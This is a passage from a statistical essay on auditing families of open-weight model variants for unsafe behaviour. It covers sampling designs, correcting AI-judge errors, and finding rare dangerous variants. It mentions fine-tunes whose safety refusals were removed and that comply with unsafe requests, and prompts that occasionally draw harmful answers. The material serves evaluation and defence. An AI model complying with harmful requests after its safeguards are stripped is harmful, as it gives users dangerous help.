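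The models gave substantial help in 14.7% of answers about human trafficking and 85.7% of answers about designing surveillance. A tester who took all 25 prompts from one domain could therefore get a very different average depending on the domain.

Converting Bugaud's figures into variances per domain and per model allows a rough comparison. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 variants through the same seven domains and treats those domains as a random sample of all kinds of harm. If the variants differ as much as the five models did, the choice of domains contributes about 300 times as much error variance as the choice of variants. Such a tester should add domains long before adding variants.

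However, the 15% for model identity is weak evidence about how much fine-tunes of a single base model differ. The five models were official releases from Google, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek, with 12 to 70 billion weights, so they differed in ancestry, size and safety training. Fine-tunes should be more alike because they share an ancestor, but they could also differ more because some makers remove refusals on purpose. It is unclear from five official releases which effect is larger.

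Five models are also too few to estimate the variance between models. Even if they had been a random sample from a bell-shaped population, which they were not, the 95% interval for that variance would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, advises researchers to treat models as a random factor if they want to generalise to other models, and as a fixed factor if they care only about the models they tested. Bugaud's data suit treating models as fixed.

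The percentages also depend on what else varied in the study. Bugaud chose domains that differ in how fully criminal law covers them, which probably increased the domains' share and reduced the models' share. Answers about trafficking alone would give a different split.

A pilot study can measure the spread among variants directly. Testing 50 random fine-tunes on 25 prompts each would use 5% of the budget in the example above. Under the same assumption of a bell-shaped distribution, this would narrow the interval for the variance to between 0.70 and 1.55 times the estimate. Short tests make variants look more different than they are. Subtracting the within-variant variance divided by 25 from the variance of the observed scores corrects for this.

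### Correcting for an imperfect judge

The margin of 1.9 points at the start of this section assumes that every verdict is right. An AI judge can miss unsafe variants and flag safe ones. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe variants that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe variants that it clears.

If 80 of the 1,000 variants in a sample are unsafe, a judge with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95% flags 60 of them, along with 46 of the 920 safe variants. That is 106 flagged variants in total, so the true share behind the 10.6% could be 8%, which is outside the interval from 8.7% to 12.5%.

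The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such errors in medical screening in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same count of right and wrong flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

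In the example this is (0.106 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.056/0.70 = 8%.

The correction divides by 0.70, which widens the margin from 1.9 to 2.7 points even if the tester knows both error rates exactly. Usually people have to estimate those rates by checking some of the judge's verdicts, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this uncertainty. If people check a random 200 variants, about 16 of them unsafe, the margin grows to about 5.5 points.

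The tester could get a smaller margin, 3.8 points, by ignoring the judge and using the share of those 200 variants that people labelled unsafe. A method called PPI++ uses both the human labels and the judge's flags. It starts from the share people labelled unsafe and adjusts it based on how the judge's flag rate differs between the labelled variants and the full sample. Its margin here would be about 3.1 points by the usual large-sample formula. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when the labelled set has a different mix of safe and unsafe cases from the sample, because it remains valid as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

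The formula can also give impossible answers. A judge with 95% specificity flags 5% of a perfectly safe family, so any flagged share below 5% gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's sensitivity from 70 labels and its specificity from 94, and set the corrected share to zero whenever the judge flagged less than 3.2%. For one catalogue in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. The formula also cannot correct for a judge that flags nothing, as happened in one case in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where people had confirmed 23 defects.

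Low rates are especially hard to correct for judge error. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two AI judges rate the answers of 21 models. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. A false-alarm rate of 1.12% would be enough to produce the higher figure, so a tester would need to know the judge's specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point.

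### When the judge errs more on some variants

The Rogan-Gladen correction applies one sensitivity and one specificity to every variant, but a judge may be less accurate on some variants than on others. Llama Guard, for example, was less accurate on the single-letter answers of narrowly trained models.

Suppose that 10% of the family are narrow fine-tunes of this sort, and that the judge's specificity is only 55% on them and 95% on the rest. In both groups, sensitivity is 75% and the true unsafe share is 8%. The judge flags 14.3% of the family. A tester who measured specificity only on ordinary variants would use 95% and get a corrected share of 13.3%, far above the true 8%.

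If people instead label a random sample of the whole family, they will find an average specificity of about 91%, and the correction again gives 8%. The correction therefore works for a family average even if the judge's error rates differ between variants, provided that the labels come from a random sample of the same family.

Comparisons between groups within the family are still inaccurate. If the tester applies the average specificity of 91% to each group, the corrected share is 58% for the narrow fine-tunes and 2.4% for the others, although the true share is 8% in both.

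*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an error of this kind in real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions with known answers, but an AI judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma. With one shared correction for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, and the 95% interval excluded zero. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overstated the gap, at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model before sharing a correction between them. This is impractical for 1,000 variants, but a tester can do it for a few broad groups.

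## What is gained by dividing the population into groups?

Stratified sampling, unlike simple random sampling, uses what the tester already knows about the family. The tester divides the variants into groups (strata), draws a random sample from each, and weights the results by group size. This usually makes the overall average slightly more precise, and it can make the estimate for a small group several times more precise.

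### Forming the groups

The groups must be based on facts the tester knows about every variant before testing. Hugging Face's metadata can include a model's task, language, licence, downloads, creation date and parent, as Laufer and colleagues describe. Taraghi and colleagues found 50,465 adapters among 833,149 models by selecting those with both an adapter tag and a configuration file, then dropped 483 because the file was invalid.

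Each variant must belong to exactly one group, so the tester needs a rule for overlaps. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found that more than half of the public models with modified safety behaviour came in GGUF, a file format for running models on home computers. Many of these would count both as compressed copies and as models with their safety removed. In the running example, any variant labelled as having its safety removed goes in the safety-removed group, whatever its other features. The family then divides as follows.

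| Group | Variants | Truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A: compressed copies and light adapters | 60,000 | 2% |
| B: task fine-tunes and merges | 38,000 | 20% |
| C: variants labelled as having safety removed | 2,000 | 90% |

The tester knows each group's size but not its unsafe share. After sampling every group, the tester multiplies each group's estimated unsafe share by that group's fraction of the family and adds the results. With perfect estimates, this gives 0.60 × 2% + 0.38 × 20% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.6%.

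### Dividing 1,000 tests between the groups

The simplest plan is proportional allocation, which gives A 600 tests, B 380 and C 20. The standard error of the overall estimate is

√(sum over groups of (fraction of family)² × p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the unsafe share in a group and n is the number of tests it gets. The result is 0.86 percentage points, compared with 0.97 for a simple random sample. A simple random sample might happen to include 30 variants from C instead of 20, which would push the estimate up. Stratification removes this source of error. It does not remove the chance differences between variants in the same group, which account for 78% of the variance here.

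Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, showed that it is better to make the number of tests in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, because a group needs more tests if it is large or its members differ a lot. For a yes-or-no result, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.14 in A, 0.40 in B and 0.30 in C. Multiplying by size gives 8,400, 15,200 and 600, so A gets 347 tests, B 628 and C 25. The standard error falls to 0.77 points. A simple random sample would need about 1,620 tests to match it.

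The table compares these plans with two others. The last three columns show the 95% margin of error for each group.

| Plan | Tests in A, B, C | Overall standard error | Margin in A | Margin in B | Margin in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 600, 380, 20 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 13 |
| Proportional | 600, 380, 20 | 0.86 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 13 |
| Neyman | 347, 628, 25 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 12 |
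| Extra tests for C | 300, 500, 200 | 0.84 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Equal | 333, 333, 334 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

Even the best allocation reduces the overall standard error by only a fifth. But giving C 200 tests shrinks its margin of error from 13 points to about 4, and the overall estimate is still slightly more precise than under proportional allocation. Neyman's allocation is best only for the overall average, so a tester who wants to report on each group separately should use a different one.

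Neyman's allocation also depends on standard deviations that nobody knows before testing, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise. Suppose a tester gives 500 tests to C because it looks the most dangerous, 400 to A and only 100 to B. The standard error rises to 1.58 points, far worse than with no groups. C makes up only 2% of the family, so measuring it precisely does little to improve the estimate of the overall average. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment could do worse than proportional allocation, which he recommended when investigators had no good information about the spread. In a survey of Polish workers, investigators sampled 235 small districts to measure the variation within strata before drawing the main sample of 1,621 districts out of 123,383.

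### Counting variants or counting uses

When a tester samples groups at different rates, the raw share of unsafe variants in the sample is misleading. Under Neyman's allocation, the tester might find 7 unsafe variants in A, 126 in B and 22 in C, which is 15.5% of the 1,000 tested. That share is distorted because the tester sampled B more heavily than A.

The general remedy comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It divides each result by that variant's inclusion probability:

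estimated total = sum over tested variants of (result / inclusion probability)

The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* uses the term "design weight" for one divided by the inclusion probability. The weight is roughly the number of variants that each tested one represents. A variant in A had a 347 in 60,000 chance of being tested, so its weight is about 173. The weights in B and C are about 60.5 and 80. The estimated number of unsafe variants is therefore 7 × 173 + 126 × 60.5 + 22 × 80, or about 10,600, which gives the correct rate of 10.6%.

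The inclusion probabilities can also differ between variants. If the tester draws variants in proportion to their downloads, the plain average of the results estimates the share of downloads that go to unsafe variants, which can be very different from the share of variants that are unsafe. The next table shows two possible download patterns for the same family, assuming that popular and unpopular variants in a group are equally likely to be unsafe.

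| | Share of variants | Downloads, first pattern | Downloads, second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Group B | 38% | 9.9% | 60% |
| Group C | 2% | 0.1% | 20% |
| **Unsafe share** | **10.6%** | **3.9%** | **30.4%** |

The family looks much safer by use than by count in the first pattern, where most people download plain compressed copies, and much less safe in the second. A single model can have an even larger effect. If one unsafe fine-tune accounted for 40% of all downloads and every other variant were safe, the unsafe share would be 40% by use and 0.001% by count.

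Neither way of sampling works well for both purposes when downloads are as concentrated as they are on Hugging Face. Suppose again that 1,500 of the 100,000 variants receive 99.2% of the downloads. If we drew 1,000 times in proportion to downloads, only about eight draws would come from the other 98,500 variants. An estimate of the share of variants that are unsafe would depend almost entirely on those eight, each representing more than 12,000 variants. A simple random sample would instead miss nearly all of the popular variants.

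A tester who needs both figures can split the sample, drawing 500 variants in proportion to downloads and 500 with equal chances. If about 10% are unsafe by each measure, each estimate has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The equal-chance half is also necessary because variants with no downloads can't appear in the other half.

Downloads can be concentrated within a group too. Among the safety-modified models that Sokhansanj studied, the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, so an estimate weighted by use for a group like C would depend largely on a few uploaders.

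### Groups with only a few tests

Testers often want results for finer groups than A, B and C. Suppose B covers 40 tasks and testers check ten models for each. If five of the ten medical fine-tunes are unsafe, the estimate for medicine is 50%, but the margin of error is about 30 points. The average for all of B, 20%, is much more precise but ignores any difference between medicine and the other tasks.

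Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. A hierarchical model treats the tasks' true rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates how widely they are spread. Each task's estimate is then

w × (its own rate) + (1 − w) × (average for all tasks)

w = (variance between tasks) / (variance between tasks + sampling variance)

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance between tasks is 0.01. The remaining variance is 0.15 for a single test, and averaging ten tests reduces it to 0.015. So w is 0.4, and the estimate for medicine is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. With 100 tests, w would be 0.87, and the same 50% would shrink only to 46%. Over all 40 tasks, partial pooling reduces the typical error with ten tests from about 12 points to 8.

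Partial pooling improves estimates on average across tasks, but it can make the estimate for an unusual task worse. If 60% of medical fine-tunes were unsafe, the partially pooled estimate would average 36%. Partial pooling is therefore a poor way to look for the worst groups, unless the tester also reports the unpooled results.

Government statisticians use related methods, called small-area estimation, for districts where a national survey reached only a few households. They usually pull each district's estimate towards a prediction based on known facts, such as the district's age structure, instead of towards the national average. A tester could likewise predict a task's rate from the size of the models and the method of fine-tuning. Unlike a plain stratified estimate, the result would then depend partly on whether the prediction model is right.

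Poststratification helps when the tester has already drawn a simple random sample. Suppose the sample contains 590 variants from A, 380 from B and 30 from C, of which 12, 76 and 27 are unsafe. The raw unsafe share is 11.5%, which is too high because C is overrepresented. Weighting the three observed rates by the true group sizes lowers the estimate to 10.6%. In large samples this is nearly as precise as proportional stratification. Pollsters often combine it with partial pooling, using a hierarchical model to estimate rates for many small groups and then averaging those rates, weighted by group size.

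### Combining cheap scores with expensive labels

Groups are also useful when a tester has a cheap automatic score for every variant but full tests for only a few. Suppose an AI judge flags 26% of all variants in B. Among the 628 that get a full test it flags 27%, and the full tests find 20.5% unsafe. PPI++, the method from the previous section, then gives this estimate for B:

20.5% + λ × (26% − 27%)

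Here λ (lambda) controls how much the scores count. At 0 the tester ignores them, and at 1 the estimate becomes 19.5%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies PPI++ to each group separately, with its own λ, and weights the results by group size. If a judge flags too many variants in one group and too few in another, the labels in each group correct the judge's error there.

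In a simulation with two groups, stratification did not help when the judge's errors were similar in both. When the judge's bias differed between groups, ordinary PPI++ was barely better than using the labels alone, but stratified PPI++ was much better. Fisch and colleagues also tested stratification on real data, including 2,727 summaries that people had rated for whether the source document supported them. They sorted the summaries into ten groups by automatic score. With 300 human ratings, their method gave an interval about as narrow as the one from 600 ratings without scores or groups.

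That comparison combines two gains, one from choosing the sample better and one from correcting the estimate afterwards. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, published in October. They took collections of answers that people had already rated in full, hid the ratings, and revealed only those that each method selected. Three collections recorded which of two answers people preferred, and a fourth recorded whether the cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. In the main comparisons, the methods received a quarter of the ratings.

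Most of the gain came from the sampling. The baseline was a proportional sample from ten groups of answers with similar scores and a weighted average of the human ratings alone. Without these groups, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for at least ten of the 19 systems. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction, calculated with full knowledge of the human ratings, reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. Correction helped much more without the groups, reducing the error on the preference data by about 5% to 38%. Grouping and correction largely use the same information, so a tester who has done one gains little from the other.

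Unequal allocation was less predictable. Liu and colleagues used the judge's uncertainty to guess where human ratings would vary most, and gave those groups more of the budget. This halved the error for one system and raised it by 72% for another. For the second system, the judge rated the answers in its highest-scoring group as almost certainly good, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5, although people accepted only 77% of its answers.

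Some methods spent part of the budget on a pilot to learn the variation. The most successful of these had a lower error than allocation by scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, partly because the pilot results influenced how many further labels each group received. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups and no correction. They also warn against making too many groups. With 100 labels on one data set, using ten score groups for each of four kinds of task left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels, and using five per kind of task gave a lower error.

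These experiments sampled answers, not model variants, so the sizes of the gains may differ. But the arithmetic of stratification is the same, so if a tester already has groups A, B and C, a correction is unlikely to add much unless the scores also distinguish variants within each group.

### When variants are in the wrong group

Metadata on Hugging Face are often missing or wrong. An earlier analysis cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that only 14% of 159,000 models disclosed their training data. Labels can also be misleading. The Abliterated model in Han and Takahashi's audit lost little safety, although its label implies that its refusals were removed.

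Such errors do not bias the overall estimate if the tester draws at random within each listed group and uses the listed sizes as weights. Suppose half of the 2,000 variants in C have no label and are therefore listed in B. The listed B then has 39,000 variants, of which 21.8% are unsafe, and the listed C has 1,000. The weighted average is still 10.6%, and with proportional allocation the standard error rises only from 0.86 to 0.89 points. If a third of the variants in every group had no usable metadata, the tester could put them all in a fourth group, and the standard error would be 0.90. If the labels were completely random, it would be about 0.97, as in a simple random sample.

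Neyman noted that a stratified estimate is valid whatever the strata are like, as long as the sample includes some members of each. Results for single groups need more careful interpretation. The 21.8% figure is correct for variants listed as B, but it overstates the danger of genuine task fine-tunes.

The tester must also not move sampled variants between groups while keeping the old group sizes. In the example with missing labels, a proportional sample of the listed B would include about ten variants whose safety had been removed. A tester who moved those ten to C but kept the old sizes would get 9.9% instead of 10.6%, because the ten represented about 1,000 variants in B, and moving them leaves the rest of those variants unrepresented.

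Out-of-date group sizes cause a similar error. WYSU (2026), an American radio station, reported in May that removing a model's guardrails had recently become much easier and more popular. If group C had doubled to 4,000 variants since the tester counted it, the true unsafe share would be 12.2%, but weights based on the old count would still give 10.6%.

The estimate is also biased if the tester picks convenient members of a group. Suppose the tester chooses variants in B that have good documentation and run without trouble, and only 10% of these are unsafe, compared with 20% of all variants in B. With proportional allocation, the overall estimate is then 6.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.4% to 8.2%, which excludes the true value. Ten times as many tests would narrow the interval to 6.4% to 7.2%. Weighting by group size does not correct the bias, because it comes from how variants are chosen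 within the group. Replacing a variant that fails to load with one that works can introduce the same bias.

Matching the sample to known averages is not a reliable substitute for random selection. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) recounts how the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani chose 29 of 214 districts from the 1921 census so that seven averages almost exactly matched those of the whole country. Neyman showed that the sample differed substantially from the country on other important variables. He also criticised a Bulgarian survey that had favoured typical villages within each stratum, since this would understate how much villages vary. A tester who chose the most typical fine-tunes would likewise understate how much fine-tunes vary.

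Neyman did accept deliberate selection for studying how one quantity depends on another, where choosing extreme cases gives more precision. Deliberate selection can also show that something is possible. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* covers 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models and tests 20 that it describes as representative. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied with unsafe requests as often as others with 70 billion. A few examples are enough to show that this happens, but if the 20 were chosen by judgement, they cannot show how common small models like these are among the 8,608.

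## Can a sample find a rare dangerous variant, or show there is none?

Enough random tests can find a dangerous variant, but only testing the whole family can show that there are none. A dangerous variant here is rarer and worse than the unsafe variants counted so far. It might, for example, give a user effective help with a biological weapon.

### How many tests it takes to find one

Suppose a share p of the family is dangerous. One random draw misses with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one find sets this equal to 5% and solves for n:

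n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table applies this to the family of 100,000, with the cost at $1,995 per full test.

| Dangerous share | Dangerous variants | Tests needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | $118,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | $597,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | $6.0 million |
| 0.01% | 10 | 29,956 | $59.8 million |

A trait that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests to find. The formula assumes independent draws, so it overstates the number of tests needed when the sample is a large part of the family. If the tester never draws the same variant twice, about 25,900 tests are enough for the last row. If only one variant were dangerous, a 95% chance of finding it would take 95,000 tests, or 95% of the family. Family size therefore matters a great deal when the tester is looking for a fixed number of variants, although it hardly matters for estimating a share.

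These figures all assume that the test detects every dangerous variant in the sample. If its sensitivity is below 100%, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − (1 − p × sensitivity)ⁿ. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for livestock disease. At 75% sensitivity, the number of tests in the third row rises from 2,995 to 3,993.

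### What a clean sample leaves open

If a tester runs n tests and finds no dangerous variants, the same formula gives the largest share of dangerous variants that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. This upper limit is about 3/n because −ln(0.05) is about 3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit is about 0.3%, so a family of 100,000 could still contain about 300 dangerous variants. Running 10,000 clean tests would lower the limit to about 30 variants.

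As with other confidence intervals, the 95% describes how often the method works, not the chance that there are fewer than 300 dangerous variants. Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues (2014), in *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance*, point out that many practitioners confuse the two. Calculating that chance requires a starting belief about the prevalence. If every prevalence from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the limit is nearly the same as under the rule of three. With another common starting belief, a supposed 95% limit held only 87% of the time in one of the paper's examples.

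The starting belief matters most for very rare traits. Suppose a tester thinks a family is equally likely to have no dangerous variants or exactly ten. A random sample of a thousand variants would miss all ten about 90% of the time, so a clean sample lowers the probability that they exist only from 50% to about 47%. If the two possibilities were none and 300, the same clean sample would lower it to about 5%.

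Veterinary authorities have dealt with this problem for decades, because countries want to sell cattle as free of disease. The World Organisation for Animal Health (OIE) sets the international standard, and its *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022) accepts that science can't prove absence with certainty. A country has to show, at a chosen level of confidence, that any infection affects less than a specified share of its animals, called the design prevalence. One confirmed case normally voids the claim, however low the prevalence.

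For example, the European Union requires countries that claim to be free of a fox tapeworm that can kill people to be able to detect a prevalence of 1% with 95% confidence. Rusinà and Zancanaro (2026), in *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026*, checked the programmes of Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway, none of which had found a case in 12 months. The assessors' cautious figure for the sensitivity of the laboratory test is 78%, so by the formula above, a random sample would need 383 foxes instead of 299.

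Norway's laboratory measures its own sensitivity by adding known numbers of tapeworm eggs to clean samples. From 2015 to 2025, it detected eggs in 44 of 58 samples with five eggs and 109 of 123 with ten. A tester of models could similarly train a few dangerous variants and mix them in with the rest. Without such a check, a test that finds no dangerous variants may simply be unable to detect them.

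A clean result goes out of date. If the family gains 200 variants a day, after a month it has 6,000 that were not in the sample. The result also gives no evidence about hidden variants, which were never on the list the sample was drawn from.

### Searching where dangerous variants are likely to be

A tester can often find a dangerous variant with far fewer tests by sampling a group where such variants are more common. Suppose the family has 100 dangerous variants and 80 of them are in group C, the 2,000 variants labelled as having their safety removed. That is 4% of the group, so 74 random tests within C have a 95% chance of finding one. A random sample of the whole family would need 2,995 tests for the same chance.

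The other 20 dangerous variants are spread across the 98,000 variants in groups A and B. A thousand random tests there have about an 18% chance of finding any of them. Testing all 2,000 variants in C would find all 80 dangerous ones there, but the tester would still know almost nothing about these 20. Targeting makes it easier to show that dangerous variants exist, but it does little to rule them out outside the targeted group.

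The chance of finding a dangerous variant also depends on the guess about where to look. If only five of the 100 dangerous variants were in C, the 74 tests would find one about 17% of the time. Labels can lead to a wrong guess, as with the Abliterated model in Han and Takahashi's audit.

### How veterinarians justify their risk weights

Designers of targeted animal health surveys give each group a risk weight, which is how much more likely its members are to be infected than members of a reference group. A negative test from a group with a high weight is stronger evidence that the population is free of infection. The OIE standard requires scientific evidence for the weights when a non-random survey is meant to represent the whole population.

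Switzerland had been free of infectious bovine rhinotracheitis, a viral disease of cattle, since 1994, so it had few recent cases to learn from. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) chose five risk factors from the literature and discussions with national experts: contact with other herds, frequent purchases, imports, closeness to the border and many neighbouring farms. They sent 15 experts a questionnaire asking for the lowest, most likely and highest value of each factor's weight, then sent it again with the group's median answers so the experts could revise their own. The most likely weight was 4 for every factor except neighbouring farms, for which it was 2.

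The researchers combined random and targeted sampling so that they did not rely on these opinions alone. Their plan starts with 1,158 randomly chosen farms, which have a 90% chance of revealing the disease if 0.2% of herds are infected. It adds 83 farms from the groups with the highest risk, which should also have a 90% chance. The chance that both parts miss the disease is 10% × 10% = 1%, so the plan has a 99% chance of detecting it. A purely random survey would need 2,259 farms instead of 1,241 to reach 99%, and would cost about €965,000 instead of €581,000. The researchers chose the 83 farms to reach 90% even with weights near the low end of the experts' range. If the weights were completely wrong, the random farms would still have a 90% chance of revealing the disease.

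Blickenstorfer and colleagues also checked the factors against three farms that had an outbreak in 2009. All three had at least one factor, but so did 60% of all Swiss farms, so three farms picked at random would all have at least one about one time in five. One of the three had four factors, which is better evidence because fewer than 1% of farms had that many. But the targeted part of the plan included only farms with at least four factors, so only the random part could detect an outbreak on a farm with one or two.

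Where a disease is already present, researchers can estimate the weights from data. Heisey and colleagues used tests of more than 20,000 mule deer in Colorado for chronic wasting disease, a fatal brain disease. Among females suspected of having the disease, 40 of 111 were infected, compared with 313 of 10,046 adult males killed by hunters. After allowing for uncertainty, they counted one suspect female as 13.5 hunted males. To show that prevalence among adult males is below 1%, a survey therefore needs negative tests from either 297 hunted males or 22 suspect females.

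The allowance for uncertainty matters most when there are few cases. Only one of 999 hunted fawns was infected, so the allowance cut the fawns' weight from 0.03 to 0.006. Heisey and colleagues found that the precision of a weight depended mainly on the number of infected animals and hardly on the total number tested. They also warn against applying one region's weights to another without care.

Testers who know of only one or two dangerous variants can't estimate how much riskier group C is than group B. They could base their weights on a more common fault, for example by using the unsafe shares of 2%, 20% and 90% in groups A, B and C, but a maker who wants help with weapons may not use the same methods or labels as one who wants fewer refusals. The Swiss design suits that situation. A tester could draw 500 variants at random and use the other 500 tests on suspicious groups. If all the randomly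 drawn variants were clean, the upper limit on the prevalence would be about 0.6%.

### Testing the neighbours of a find

When a tester finds a dangerous variant, its close relatives may also be dangerous. Thompson (1989) formalised this idea in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*. The tester starts with a random sample. Whenever a variant proves dangerous, the tester also tests all its close relatives, then the close relatives of any that prove dangerous, until no new cases appear. In Thompson's example of counting objects scattered over a map of 400 squares, an initial sample of 10 squares grew to 45.

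For models, neighbours might be variants with the same author, data set or parent. The tester has to fix the rule for choosing neighbours before testing, and if testing X can lead to Y, testing Y must be able to lead to X. Missing tags and cards make the rule hard to apply, because the tester may not be able to find all the variants trained on one data set.

The method also biases the plain average upwards, because finding one dangerous variant leads the tester to others. Suppose the 100 dangerous variants come from five authors, each of whom has published 30 variants, 20 of them dangerous. The tester draws 1,000 variants, finds one that is dangerous, and tests the other 29 by the same author. That gives 20 dangerous variants in 1,029 tests, or 1.9%, although the true prevalence is 0.1%.

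To correct this, Thompson adapted the Horvitz-Thompson method, which divides each result by its inclusion probability. He calls a set of linked cases a network, and any hit on a network brings in all of it. A network of m cases enters the sample with probability of about

1 − (1 − initial sample / family)ᵐ

The chance that a 1% initial sample includes at least one of 20 cases is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. The estimated number of dangerous variants is 20/0.182, or about 110, close to the true 100. The author's ten harmless variants count only if the initial sample included them.

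The correction removes the bias but doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate than a simple random sample of the same total size. Thompson also gives a simpler estimator, which replaces each initial result with the average for its network. This is more precise only if results vary enough within networks. When the trait is yes-or-no, every member of a network has the same result, so the extra tests can't improve that estimator. The version based on inclusion probabilities can be more precise, but in a yes-or-no example on Thompson's map, it was more precise than a simple random sample only when the initial sample covered at least an eighth of the squares. With 10 initial squares, its variance was 72% higher than the simple random sample's.

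Testing neighbours requires fewer extra tests in the model example, only about 26 on average. The standard error of the estimated total is still about 95 variants, compared with 98 for a simple random sample of 1,026. Both are nearly as large as the 100 variants the tester is trying to count.

On average, adaptive sampling finds 18 of the 100 dangerous variants, while a simple random sample of about the same size finds one. But it doesn't make finding at least one any more likely, and the initial sample of a thousand still misses all 100 about 37% of the time.

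Adaptive cluster sampling is much better for estimating quantities that vary widely within clusters, such as the number of dangerous tasks each variant can complete. In Thompson's most tightly clustered example, with counts instead of yes-or-no results, it was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as simple random sampling. It does less well where cases are not clustered, as *Estimation of relative efficiency of adaptive cluster vs traditional sampling designs* (2013) notes in a study of shark arrivals.

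### Rare variants and rare behaviour

A fault can be rare within a variant, although so far we have treated each variant as either dangerous or not and assumed that a test usually reveals which. If one variant in a thousand answers every request for a weapon, a tester finds the fault by testing more variants. If every variant answers one such request in a thousand, the tester finds it by using more prompts.

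Short tests are bad at finding the second kind. If a fault appears on one prompt in 1,000, a test with 25 prompts, the number that was enough to estimate an average, has only a 1 − 0.999²⁵ ≈ 2.5% chance of revealing it. Passing that test is therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks the fault.

A fault can be rare both across variants and across prompts. Suppose 1% of variants have a fault that appears on one prompt in 1,000, and loading a variant takes as much of the testing budget as running 200 prompts. The table shows how much testing gives a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

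| Prompts per variant | Chance of seeing the fault in a faulty variant | Variants needed | Total cost, in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 12,100 | 2.7 million |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3,150 | 940,000 |
| 600 | 45% | 660 | 530,000 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 345 | 760,000 |

The plan that uses the fewest resources runs about 600 prompts per variant, and a plan with 25 prompts per variant uses five times as many resources. The best number of prompts depends on how rare the fault is within a variant, which the tester usually doesn't know in advance.

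Ecologists have a similar problem with animals that are hard to detect. A frog may live in a pond but stay silent on the night of a visit, so they visit each pond several times and fit an occupancy model, which estimates both the share of ponds with frogs and the chance of detecting them on one visit.

A tester can do the same with two rounds of different prompts for each variant. If a faulty variant shows its fault in any one round with probability d, it does so in both rounds with probability d² and in exactly one with probability 2d(1 − d). This gives

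d = (2 × number faulty in both rounds) / (2 × number faulty in both rounds + number faulty in one)

Suppose 8 variants show the fault in both rounds and 24 in only one. Then d is 16/40, or 40%, and a faulty variant goes undetected in both rounds 0.6² = 36% of the time. The 32 variants caught are therefore about 64% of the total, so the sample contains an estimated 50 faulty variants.

The second round needs new prompts. If the tester repeats the old ones, a variant that reacts to one particular prompt will probably fail both times, and the test will look more sensitive than it is. This simple model also assumes that all faulty variants are equally easy to catch. If the sample contained another 50 faulty variants that showed the fault in only 2.5% of rounds, the tester would expect to catch two or three. The estimate would be about 56, but the true number would be 100.

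Repeated rounds don't help if the tester never sees the fault. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast such faults within one model. A prompt that gets a refusal on one try may get a harmful answer on another, so each prompt has some probability, perhaps tiny, of getting a harmful answer. The researchers measured this probability for each prompt in a small set. After a mathematical transformation, the ten highest values fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect among many more prompts.

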